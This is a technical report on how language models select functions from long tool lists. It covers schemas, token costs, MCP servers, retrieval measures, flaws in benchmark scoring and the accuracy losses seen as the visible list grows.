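# Function calling with long tool lists: why selection degrades, and how tool graphs narrow the choice

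## How a language model calls a function

Function calling, also called tool calling, lets a language model do more than write text. On its own, a model has no access to today's weather, a company's database or anyone's mailbox. With function calling, a developer gives the model written descriptions of some operations, which developers call either functions or tools. The model responds to a request by writing the name of one operation and the inputs it needs, and ordinary software then carries the operation out. AI agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps instead of answering once, depend on function calling for almost everything they do.

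The model chooses a function from the list of descriptions. As the list grows, models more often pick the wrong function or fail to write a usable call, and the effect is usually largest in small models.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose somebody asks an assistant what the weather is in Paris, which is the example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers. The developer has written a program called get_weather that fetches a forecast. Around the model sits more software, the harness, which builds the model's prompt, runs its calls and enforces limits on tokens and turns. The harness holds a short text about get_weather, known as a schema:

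```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report the current weather for one place",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, for example Paris, France"
      }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The schema gives the function's name, its purpose, and the type of each parameter (an input the function accepts). This function has one required parameter, a text string called "city".

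The harness puts the schema into the prompt, together with the user's question. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation, in a syntax that its models learned in training. The model therefore receives each function as text, and the wording of that text is the only information it has about the function when choosing which one to call.

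If the request calls for a function, the model then outputs a structured call instead of a sentence, containing the name get_weather and the argument "Paris, France" for the parameter "city". The function runs only when the harness parses the call, finds the program with that name and runs it with that argument. The harness gets back, say, a temperature of 25 degrees and adds this result to the conversation under an identifier that ties it to the call. It then sends the schemas, question, call and result to the model, which either answers the user or writes another call. This loop repeats as many times as the task needs. A single output can also contain several calls, or none.

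A function call can fail in several ways, some easier to detect than others. If the output does not parse, the harness has nothing to run. If the model names a function that does not exist, the server that holds the functions returns an error such as "Unknown tool". If the name is right but an argument is invalid, such as a date in the past, the server returns an error describing the problem. According to the current specification for such servers, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a model can often correct an invalid argument by trying again, but is less likely to recover from an unknown function name. A well-formed call to the wrong function may produce no error at all, in which case the harness runs it, a plausible result comes back, and the conversation continues. OpenAI's strict mode forces the arguments to fit the schema, but it does not ensure that the model chose the right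 function.

### What a schema costs

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the schema above, which has about 245 characters without its indentation, is about 60 tokens. The exact number depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic's newer models use about 30 percent more tokens than its older ones for the same text.

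*Token counting*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives a measured count of 403 input tokens for a request with a very similar weather schema and a one-line question. The question can account for only about a dozen of those tokens and the schema for well under a hundred, which leaves around 300. These are probably standing instructions about tool use, which the provider adds once however many functions there are. Multiplying 403 by the length of the list would therefore greatly overestimate the token count.

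Most working schemas are longer than the weather example because they have more parameters and more explanation. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of roughly 200 tokens per function. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) adopts a developers' rule of thumb of 200 to 500. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports a lower figure for the payments company PayPal, where the schemas of more than 2,000 functions came to 140,200 tokens, or about 70 each. The middle column below is the main estimate, and the outer two show roughly how far a real system may differ from it.

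| Functions in the prompt | At 70 tokens each | At 200 tokens each | At 500 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 7,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 35,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

These numbers matter because a model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and the schemas share that window with the conversation, the results of earlier calls and the model's reasoning. At 200 tokens each, ten schemas take up 1% of a 200,000-token window, a hundred take up 10%, and five hundred take up half. If the window held only 32,000 tokens, 160 such schemas would fill the whole window.

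The harness also has to send the full list with every request, because a language model retains nothing between requests, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) points out in a comparison of ways to give agents tools. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* works through a plausible business case with 120 functions of 395 tokens each and a conversation of 30 turns. The schemas occupy 47,400 tokens of the window, and the model processes 1.42 million tokens of them over the whole conversation. Providers reduce the cost through prompt caching, which stores the processed form of an opening that has not changed since the last request. Saha and colleagues note that, even with caching, the schemas fill the same share of the window and the model still chooses from the entire list each time.

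An agent can have many abilities without a long list of schemas. If it works through a computer's command line, it needs only one schema, for running a command, and relies on what the model learned in training about the hundreds of programs it can start that way. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* mentions an estimate that functions supplied by separate servers use 35 times as many tokens as equivalent command-line tools. The benchmark's developers attribute that ratio to large lists and large numbers of calls, though people often quote it as if it were a fixed property of the technology.

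### Why the lists became long

When a developer writes every function by hand for one application, the list tends to stay short. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software, made long lists easier to build. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and other large developers, including OpenAI and Google, have since built it into their products. The owner of a service writes one program, called an MCP server, that offers a set of functions in a standard form. Any application that follows the protocol can then use those functions without custom code.

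An application of this kind, such as a coding assistant, can connect to many servers at once. It sends each server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns the name, description and input schema of each of its functions. The application then merges these lists into a single registry for the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes. When the model writes a call, the application finds the server that provides the function and sends it the call as a "tools/call" request.

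Merging makes the list long. Most MCP servers have fewer than 10 functions each, according to *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of MCP servers. But a user who connects one more server gets its whole list, including functions the user will never need. The specification allows a server's list to vary only with the caller's permissions and over time, so a server can't tailor its list to a particular connection or to what happened earlier on it. The application, or a program between it and the servers, has to do any narrowing to suit the request.

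Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that the tool definitions for a typical set-up of five servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) take up about 55,000 tokens before any work begins. That averages 11,000 tokens per server, far more than the 2,000 needed for ten functions at 200 tokens each, so these popular servers evidently have longer lists than most, wordier schemas, or both. In the extreme case, PayPal's schemas took up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1 percent of a 200,000-token window.

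MCP specifies the form of a function's description but not how much of it the model must receive. Existing implementations put the full schemas into the context window, according to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), but this long list is a default that a harness can change.

The number of available functions has grown very large. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Later in 2026, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, counted 1,328,233. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate because Stein drew on GitHub and one marketplace, while Tang and colleagues went through 17 marketplaces and extracted functions from the source code of 110,482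 projects. Their count gives an average of 12 functions per project, which is consistent with most servers having fewer than 10 if a minority have very many.

Agents typically choose from lists of 50 to 500 functions, Repantis and colleagues estimate. Many functions in the much larger pool that exists resemble one another. Tang and colleagues found that 98.5 percent of the tools they classified had at least one near-equivalent somewhere. For example, 18 tools from different servers all send a message through Gmail, under names such as send_gmail_message and gmail_send. Two servers may also each offer a function called "search", so the specification recommends that the application add a prefix to tell them apart. The prefix keeps the software from confusing the two, but the model still has to work out from the descriptions which one the user needs.

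### The vocabulary of choosing

A system's catalogue is every function it could call, whether or not the model ever receives a description of it. PayPal's catalogue is its 2,000-odd registered functions. The visible list is the set of functions whose schemas are in the prompt at a given moment. At PayPal, the visible list was at first the whole catalogue. A shortlist is a visible list that the harness has cut down from the catalogue for one request or one step. The large vendors now sell versions of this in which schemas load only on demand. A distractor is a function in the visible list that the request does not need. For example, get_weather is the right choice for a question about the weather in Paris, but a distractor when the user wants to pay an invoice.

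People usually express a model's size as a parameter count. These parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and they are unrelated to the inputs of a function, which are also called parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In this report, a small model has up to about 8 billion. Stored at four bits each, 8 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes, so a model of this size can run on a laptop, a good phone or a single cheap processor.

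To build a shortlist, a harness must judge which functions suit a request before the model reads any schemas. It usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate and much smaller model computes from a piece of text. That model is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Comparing the embedding of a request with the embedding of a function's description gives a similarity score. The score is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space, and it is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they have little in common. A retriever is a program that scores the functions in the catalogue against a request, by embeddings or by some other means such as shared words, and returns the best matches.

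Scores of this kind rate each function separately. A graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them, can record how functions relate. In a tool graph, each node is a function, and a link might record that one function requires another's output.

A small example makes the difference concrete. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Graph Retriever*, use the request "Update my email to 'new@domain.com'", which takes three functions to carry out. With two distractors added, it gives a toy catalogue of five:

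| Function | What it does | Role in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Validate | Checks that a username and password belong together | First call |
| Login | Signs the user in | Second call |
| UpdateEmail | Replaces the address stored for the user | Third call |
| SendEmail | Sends a message | Distractor |
| SearchEmail | Looks for messages in a mailbox | Distractor |

The first three functions must be called in a fixed order. UpdateEmail depends on Login because the system must have the user's permission before it changes an account, and Login depends on Validate because it needs a valid combination of username and password. The request mentions neither Login nor Validate, but it contains the word "email", which appears in the names of both functions that aren't needed.

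## How tool selection is scored

Three things must go right before the email address in the last example can change. The functions the request needs must be in the visible list (availability). When they are, the model must pick the correct ones (selection) and fill in their arguments. The calls must then have the intended effect. Repantis and colleagues treat these separately because a single success rate does not show where a system failed.

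For a request that needs one function, the rate of correct choices is the rate at which the retriever shortlists the correct function multiplied by the rate at which the model then picks it. If the retriever shortlists the correct function for 90 percent of requests, and the model picks it in 80 percent of those cases, the system chooses correctly 72 percent of the time. With the same retriever, a better model could raise that to at most 90 percent.

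### Scoring a shortlist

Recall@K is the share of the required functions that appear among the top K results. Suppose a retriever ranks the five functions in the email example and puts UpdateEmail, SendEmail and SearchEmail in the top three. Recall@3 is then one third, because two of the three required functions, Validate and Login, are missing. Some studies would still count this request as a success, because the shortlist contains at least one required function. It would fail a stricter measure that requires all of them. *Toollery* (2026), which describes a system for building shortlists, calls this measure full coverage, and others call it completeness.

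All of these measures give the same number when a request needs only one function, but they can differ widely when it needs two or three. One of *Toollery*'s tests uses 3,396 real requests to an in-car assistant with 220 functions. A keyword search returned 54.5 percent of the required functions in its top ten results, but it returned every required function for only 22.4 percent of requests. The second number is the relevant one for an agent that needs every function to finish the job.

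Luck also raises these scores, and it helps more as the shortlist gets longer. If a harness shows K functions at random from a catalogue of N, the chance of including one particular function is K/N. Repantis and colleagues correct for this with a measure called bits over random, log₂(observed success rate ÷ chance success rate). Each extra bit doubles the ratio of observed success to chance. For example, a retriever might succeed for 90 percent of requests with a catalogue of 370 functions. If it shortlists 50 functions, random selection would succeed 13.5 percent of the time, and the score is 2.7 bits. If it shortlists seven, random selection would succeed 1.9 percent of the time, and the score is 5.6 bits.

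### Scoring the calls

Function-name accuracy, the simplest measure of tool selection, is the share of recorded calls for which the model names the right function, regardless of the arguments it writes. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026), a study of a small model for phones, starts with this measure and adds stricter ones.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, also checks the arguments. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes its main method, in which a program parses each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST). The tree has the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument, so differences in spacing don't matter. The program then compares the number of calls, the function names and the arguments with the accepted answer. Because the functions never have to run,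 the method is easy to extend to thousands of them.

Exact match ignores the arguments and requires the set of chosen functions to equal the recorded set, so one missing or extra function fails the whole request. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, and the best small model they trained passed on only 41.5 percent of requests. Task completion instead depends on the result. In the email example, the request succeeds if the system now stores the new address.

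The table shows how five possible outputs score on these four measures if the model has the username and password and the syntax-tree check accepts calls in any order.

| Calls the model makes | Function names | Syntax-tree check | Exact match | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate, Login, UpdateEmail | 3 of 3 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The same calls, with the new address misspelt | 3 of 3 | Fail | Pass | No |
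| UpdateEmail, Login, Validate | 3 of 3 | Pass | Pass | No |
| SearchEmail, Validate, Login, UpdateEmail | 3 of 3 | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| UpdateEmail only | 1 of 3 | Fail | Fail | No |

The third row matters most for tool graphs, because the model chose exactly the right tools but failed by calling them in the wrong order. The calls in BFCL's single-turn items don't depend on one another, so a high score on them is no evidence that a model can put calls in order. In the fourth row, the extra call is a harmless search, but exact match would have given the same score if it had been a SendEmail call, which might have sent a message to a stranger.

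### What the benchmarks put in front of the model

BFCL's single-turn items come in four main kinds. A "simple" item offers one function and needs one call. A "multiple" item offers several functions but, despite its name, also needs only one call, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out. "Parallel" items need several calls to one function, and "parallel multiple" items offer several functions and need several calls. Each kind has a "non-live" version curated by experts and a "live" version based on user contributions. Other items test whether the model refrains from calling a function when none fits.

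A simple BFCL item lists only one function, so the model has nothing to select. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Try, Check and Retry* that the other items usually have fewer than ten candidates. They ran three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the curated "multiple" items, once with each item's own list and once with only the correct function. The distractors lowered the models' scores by only 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so most of the remaining errors must lie in the arguments or the format of the call. A good BFCL score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model selects from a list of 200 functions.

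The current version, BFCL V4, dates from July 2025 and added agentic tasks such as multi-step web searches. Patil and colleagues reported that year that the best models already did very well on single-turn calls, while memory and long tasks remained difficult. Overall scores from different versions are not comparable, because the mix of tasks has changed. In June 2024, a version of GPT-4 had an overall accuracy of 88.0 percent, according to the ranking in *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), but the test was easier then. Scores on the same version can also cover different tasks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, gives its 70-billion-parameter model 70.1 percent on the single-turn part of V3, and warns that published leaderboard entries also include multi-turn tasks.

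Other benchmarks have larger catalogues or ask a different question.

| Benchmark | Functions in the catalogue | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | Dozens | Calls made in the course of a dialogue |
| TaskBench | Dozens in each domain | Planning tasks that need several linked functions |
| MetaTool | 199 | Whether a request needs a function, and which one |
| ToolMenuBench | 25, 100 or 250 | Tasks of several steps, with planted distractors |
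| BFCL, pooled by researchers | 370, 443 or 457 | Finding one function among all of the benchmark's own |
| ToolBench | More than 16,000 | Finding and using public web services |
| StableToolBench | Drawn from ToolBench | The same, with stored or simulated responses |
| ToolRet | Well over 10,000 | Retrieval only |

ToolBench uses "tool" for a whole web service, which may offer several functions, so Repantis and colleagues count 3,251 tools where others count more than 16,000 functions. Many studies use only part of ToolBench. For example, Zhou and colleagues use a subset called G3, which has 1,419 functions and requests that each need several of them. StableToolBench exists because real web services change and go offline, which can alter a model's score from month to month.

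Most of these benchmarks take the list as given and test what the model does with it. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, vary the list itself. Each of their tasks, which involve calendars, email, files and contacts, runs with 25, 100 and 250 functions while the correct sequence of calls stays the same. The distractors are of six kinds:

- functions that merely sound relevant
- near-duplicates of the correct function
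- functions that accept the same arguments but do the wrong thing
- functions that become useful only at a later step
- risky functions, such as those that delete or share files
- functions from an unrelated domain

At each step, the benchmark records whether the next correct function was visible, which function the model called, and whether the call came too early. This distinguishes cases where the model couldn't see the correct function from cases where it could but chose another. However, the catalogue is synthetic. Each function has a record of what it requires and what it changes, and the simulated environment runs on those records. Some of the filtering methods compared use the same records to decide which functions to show, so they work with perfect information, which a real catalogue rarely offers. Babu and Iyer acknowledge this limitation.

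### Turning BFCL into a long list

Researchers can use BFCL's answer key to test long tool lists by pooling the functions from many items into one catalogue. The model must then choose from the whole pool for every request. Repantis and colleagues pooled the 400 curated "simple" items, which have one function each, and got 370 different functions. *Toollery* did the same with the "multiple" items, where 200 curated requests yield 443 functions and 1,053 live requests yield 457. The schemas take up about 57,000 tokens for the 443 functions and about 84,000 for the 457, or roughly 130 and 180 tokens per function, which is a realistic load.

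Chen and colleagues instead lengthened the lists by adding random functions to each item until it had 20. Random additions are mostly easy to rule out, but a pooled catalogue is harder to choose from because it contains functions as similar as calc_area_triangle, calculate_triangle_area and calculate_area. The next two sections cover accuracy under each method, but pooling also affects the scoring itself.

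### When the answer key is wrong

BFCL's answer key was reasonable for the short list of functions that came with each request. In a pool of hundreds, another function may do the job equally well, but the key counts it as an error. In one of *Toollery*'s examples, the request is to find a recent news article about the coronavirus, and the only accepted function is search_web_tool. The retriever's top five included search_engine.query and get_news_report, which both sound sensible, but the benchmark recorded a miss. Tang and colleagues' count of near-equivalent tools showed that real catalogues have the same overlap.

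This kind of error probably grows with the list, because each added function could be another good answer that the key counts as wrong. Part of any measured fall in accuracy on a pooled catalogue may therefore come from the key rather than the model. *Toollery* gives examples of the error but no rate, so the size of the effect is unclear. Comparisons between two methods on the same pool should be less affected, since both are scored with the same faulty key. Random padding avoids much of the problem, but the distractors it adds are too easy.

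ToolBench's answer key is limited because it lists only the functions from one recorded solution to each request, and other functions may achieve the same result. Zhou and colleagues found that some of the recorded functions had no basis in the user's request and others were near-duplicates. They cleaned the key by keeping only functions that could be identified from the request. A function passed automatically if its documentation shared a content word with the request, and a large language model judged the rest.

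The cleaning makes sense for its original purpose, but it would make the benchmark unsuitable for some others. In the email example, it would probably remove Validate and Login, because nothing in the request points to either. A benchmark cleaned this way can't show much benefit from a tool graph, since a major purpose of a tool graph is to find functions that the request doesn't mention.

It also favours keyword search. The usual keyword method, BM25, scores a description by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. If the key keeps every function that shares a word with the request and drops some of those that don't, BM25 scores higher than it would with real users. Benchmarks are likely to have the same bias if their requests were written by someone looking at the function's description. On the pooled live items of BFCL, *Toollery* found the correct function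 in BM25's top ten for 93.1 percent of requests, against 97.6 percent for a retriever based on embeddings.

*HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied wording by having a model write requests in five styles, ranging from a novice who describes a problem in plain words to an expert who names the function. With 2,000 functions to search, BM25 ranked the correct one in its top ten for 61 percent of requests and embeddings did so for 88 percent. That gap of 26 points compares with under 5 on BFCL, but wording can't account for the whole difference, because the catalogue was larger and the embedding model was different. The choice of formula matters too, since TF-IDF, which also matches words, reached 75 percent. Even these requests came from a model that could see the functions' descriptions.

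### When the verdict is wrong

A small model can score zero on a function-calling benchmark even when it chooses the right tool, because the scorer may fail to read its calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that BFCL's official decoder found no calls in Phi-4-mini's answers, so the model's accuracy was 0. A more lenient parser found calls in 60 to 68 percent of the answers that needed one, and accuracy rose to 24.7 percent on the curated items and 39.2 percent on the live ones. Unreadable calls can also make a score too high on items where the model should not call a tool. In *ToLeaP* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B scores 0 on every kind of call and 100 percent on irrelevance, as would be expected if it never produced a readable call.

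Grading by the final state of a system has a similar flaw. Some of BFCL's multi-turn items leave out a function or an argument that the task needs, so the model should decline or ask. A model that does something else still passes if the stored data is unchanged. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that xLAM-2-8b, a small model trained specifically for function calling, took the right action in 10 percent of one group of these items but received credit for 73.5 percent.

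*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check of such verdicts. Three experts reviewed 496 recorded runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them.

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 112 | 11 (9.8 percent) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5 percent) |
| BFCL V4 | 200 | 40 (20.0 percent) |
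| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5 percent) |

Some verdicts were too harsh. In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Other verdicts were too lenient. An agent that should have returned two orders instead handed the customer over to a human, and it passed because the database was supposed to be unchanged.

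For BFCL, the audit's closer look at causes covers 50 multi-turn tasks, 25 of which the benchmark marked as failed. In 20 of those, the simulated system ended in a different state from the recorded one. Some of the 20 were real failures, but others differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task. The syntax-tree check on single-turn items works quite differently, so 20 percent is not a good estimate of its error rate. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have some interest in the result, because they present their own benchmark as the remedy. But an error rate of this order is not unusual. Human annotators who checked 140 records from a newer benchmark, *ToolRobustBench* (2026), agreed with its scorer on task success 89.5 percent of the time.

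Scores also vary between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and the same 95 tasks, and scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation comes from the model and part from the scoring, because another language model writes new criteria for each task in each run and judges the result against them. With this much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. If a model scored 70 percent with a short tool list and 60 percent with a long one, in one run each, the drop could easily be due to chance.

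## What happens to accuracy as the visible list grows

A longer list changes four things that could each lower accuracy: the length of the prompt, the number of options, their similarity, and the position of the correct function. Suppose a developer extends the email example from five functions to 500. At 200 tokens each, the schemas grow from 1,000 tokens to 100,000. Some of the new functions will probably resemble UpdateEmail, such as one that changes a contact's address, and UpdateEmail itself may now be tens of thousands of tokens away from the request. These four changes need different remedies. Shorter schemas, for example, would not make two similar functions easier to tell apart.

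In most of the experiments below, the visible list always included the correct function, so any loss of accuracy came from the model's choice of function, its arguments, the format of its call or a limit set by the harness.

### Losses in models from 2024 and early 2025

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) padded the function lists of 858 BFCL items with random functions from the rest of the benchmark. The prompts ranged from 8,192 tokens, with 49 functions on average, to 120,000 tokens, with 741. The study placed the correct function at five depths in the list and scored the calls with BFCL's syntax-tree check.

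Every prompt in this test had dozens of functions, yet most models scored above 90 percent on the curated "simple" items in their best condition. Accuracy fell most with the longest lists. Between its best and worst conditions, GPT-4o dropped from 94 to 76 percent, ToolACE-8B (a small model trained for function calling) from 92 to 28, and Llama-3.1-8B from 86 to 9. These figures are dated, since newer models have replaced all three.

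The models that held up best mostly named the wrong function or gave wrong arguments, while the weakest often produced calls that did not parse. At the longest setting, Mistral Large mostly stopped calling functions. When asked for the area of a triangle, it explained the formula and calculated the answer itself. When asked for prime factors, it named a function called prime_factors, although the real one was get_prime_factors. Its prompts had reached about 127,000 tokens, close to the limit of its 128K context window, so its score of zero is poor evidence of how well it chooses among 741 functions.

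Laddha and colleagues tested three low-cost models from the same period on shorter lists. Each of the 500 requests came with one correct function and a random selection of others. The table gives the percentage of requests where the model picked the correct function.

| Functions visible | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| 50 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |
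| 100 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.2 |

All three models lost 9 to 10 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest context window, was also tested on longer lists. Its score fell by less than a point between 100 and 500 functions, to 87.4 percent, and then to 65 percent with 2,000.

Overlap between functions could explain part of that late drop in accuracy. The dataset has about 2,800 functions. If the correct function has one near-equivalent among them and the distractors are a random sample, the near-equivalent will be in the visible list about 4 percent of the time with 100 functions, 18 percent with 500 and 71 percent with 2,000. The answer key lists only one of the two, so some of the errors at 2,000 functions may be reasonable choices. Overlap can't explain much of the loss between 10 and 100 functions, because the near-equivalent would rarely be in the list.

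A long list can also make a model less likely to call any function. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing or by calling functions. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5 percent of the tasks when it was given only the functions for the application in use, and 15.5 percent when it was given all 158. The drop came from tasks that a function could speed up. The share of those tasks that the model completed with a function fell from 20.4 to 12.4 percent, while the share it completed without one rose from 4.5 to 5.6 percent. Results on this benchmark fluctuate between runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

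### Length on its own

Long prompts can lower accuracy even when they contain nothing distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the facts and the question, and put thousands of tokens of irrelevant text between them. To check that the model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to recite the whole problem word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2 percent.

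Distraction does not fully explain the drop, since accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space and when the facts came directly before the question. In the strictest test, Du and colleagues masked the filler so the model could not use it. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on adding up three numbers from a list fell from 97 to 47 percent. Du and colleagues link this to training, which may give models too little practice with information that far apart.

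The larger commercial models of the time lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 on exam questions and none on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. None of these tasks involves choosing a function. But 30,000 tokens is only about 150 schemas of 200 tokens each, so length alone could account for part of the accuracy the small models lost in Kate and colleagues' test.

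Shortening the prompt should therefore also help, even if the model could already find everything in it. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B first recite the facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt was 26,250 tokens long, this raised the model's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent.

### Functions that resemble one another

The number of options is hard to separate from length, because every option adds text. Similarity is easier to vary, since a few well-chosen functions are enough. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) started with 200 BFCL items that averaged 2.7 functions each, mostly unrelated. One language model wrote similar but distinct requests, and another wrote functions to serve them. After the researchers removed functions that duplicated the original, the lists averaged 5.6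 functions. For example, an item about the most points scored in a single NBA game gained a function for the most points in a career.

All nine models lost accuracy, by between 1 and 8 percent. Granite-3.1-8B, a small model, fell from 94.5 to 87.0 percent. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 97.5 to 96.5 percent, a difference of only two requests. Choosing the wrong function accounted for 23 to 56 percent of the new errors, depending on the model, and many of the others were wrong arguments for the right function. One request was for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League. A model called a function that returns the whole league table instead of the one that returns a single team's ranking. The benchmark counted this as an error, although the table contains the answer.

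Adding three similar functions lowered Granite's accuracy by 7.5 points, whereas Laddha and colleagues had to add 90 random functions to lower their models' accuracy by 10 points. This suggests that the similarity of the functions matters more than how many there are, but the two studies used different models and requests. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor left testing three unrelated functions to future work.

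In Laddha and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 98.4 percent of the time when it chose from ten functions, nine of them random. It also chose from the top ten results of an embedding retriever, which included the correct function for 87.6 percent of requests. Gemini picked the correct function for 76 percent of all requests, or about 87 percent of those where it was listed. Both lists had ten functions, so accuracy most likely fell because the retrieved functions were more alike. The same calculation for a keyword retriever gives 97 percent, perhaps because functions that merely share words with a request are easier to rule out. Gemini's 76 percent overall accuracy with the embedding retriever was still better than the 65 percent it reached when shown all 2,000 functions.

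A newer benchmark, *ToolMATH* (2026), controls similarity directly by using as distractors the 100 candidate functions whose embeddings are closest to those of the correct ones.

### Where the correct function stands

If two functions are almost equally suitable, models tend to choose the one listed first. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) gave five models a choice between two tools for placing an order. When the tools differed only in tool name or server name, the models picked the first in 92 to 100 percent of trials. A more substantial difference could override the effect of position. In 97 percent of trials, the GPT model in the test chose the tool that listed its parameters separately, regardless of position.

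*Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a similar bias with identical listings, where being first raised a tool's share of choices by 72 points in two models. But when one description praised a tool whose stated limit was too small for the request, one of those two models strongly favoured the second position instead. This kind of bias matters to companies that compete for an agent's calls, but it does less harm to accuracy when either tool would do the job. It is also easy to control for. *BiasBusters* (2025) runs every request five times and rotates a list of five interchangeable functions so that each one takes every position.

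In a long list, position also affects whether a model finds the only correct function. With 741 functions visible, ToolACE-8B scored from 28 to 71 percent on Kate and colleagues' simple items, depending on where the correct function was in the list. ToolACE-8B and Llama-3.1-70B both did better when it was near the end, closer to the user's request. Granite-3.1-8B did worst when it was in the middle, and GPT-4o's score varied by only about 9 points. A test that always put the correct function in the same place could therefore make ToolACE-8B look fairly good or very bad.

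When Jia and colleagues shuffled an alphabetical list, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 20.5 to 22.7 percent. All of the improvement was on tasks that the functions couldn't speed up, so it may have been due to chance.

### The same tasks with 8 and 128 functions

The most informative test of current models is *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026), which evaluated 21 configurations from seven organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A configuration is a model with its provider and harness settings. The tasks are office work with invented records. In one, the agent must look up an overdue case's status, promised date and contact person to decide whether to escalate it. A program checks the answer, the records cited as evidence and any changes made to the data.

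The visible list holds 8, 32 or 128 functions, always including the ones the task needs. Each added function is a near copy of a needed one but belongs to a different workspace, region or collection. The prompt gives an exact rule for telling them apart, which is to use only functions whose three labels match those in the request. Xu and colleagues also ran the added functions 13,158 times and none returned a record, so a distractor could not have been an equally good answer, whereas in a pooled BFCL catalogue it can be. The schemas for 128 functions take up about 55,000 bytes, or very roughly 14,000 tokens, which is a small part of a modern context window.

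Going from 8 to 128 functions lowered the success rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and the rate fell in 34 of the 36 groups of tasks. In these tests, the harness removed the unneeded functions as soon as the model had successfully called a needed one. No real harness could do that, because it would have to know in advance which functions were needed. When all 128 functions stayed visible throughout, the loss was 17.5 points.

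Xu and colleagues also made the tasks harder in other ways, which had much less effect on average than the long list. Models did about as well on tasks that required six lookups instead of two, and changing the format of the returned records lowered scores by at most 3.7 points. Most of the loss with the long list had little to do with choosing between functions, even though these averages make the list look like a serious problem for current models.

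### The completion cap

The harness allowed each response at most 1,024 tokens. This completion cap covers everything the model generates, which with many providers includes the reasoning it produces before it answers or calls a tool. A response that reaches the cap stops there, even if it is unfinished, and in this benchmark the task counts as failed.

The 1,024-token cap leaves plenty of room for the call itself. The median response in successful runs was 152 tokens, and 99 percent were no longer than 476. But a model that reasons at length can reach the cap before it calls anything. The share of runs cut off by the cap rose from 1.6 percent with 8 functions to 13.6 percent with 128, where the cutoff nearly always came before the first call.

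The providers reported reasoning token counts for nine configurations. In those configurations, the cap cut off 171 first responses when the list had 128 functions, and 120 of those responses contained only reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 95 of the 120.

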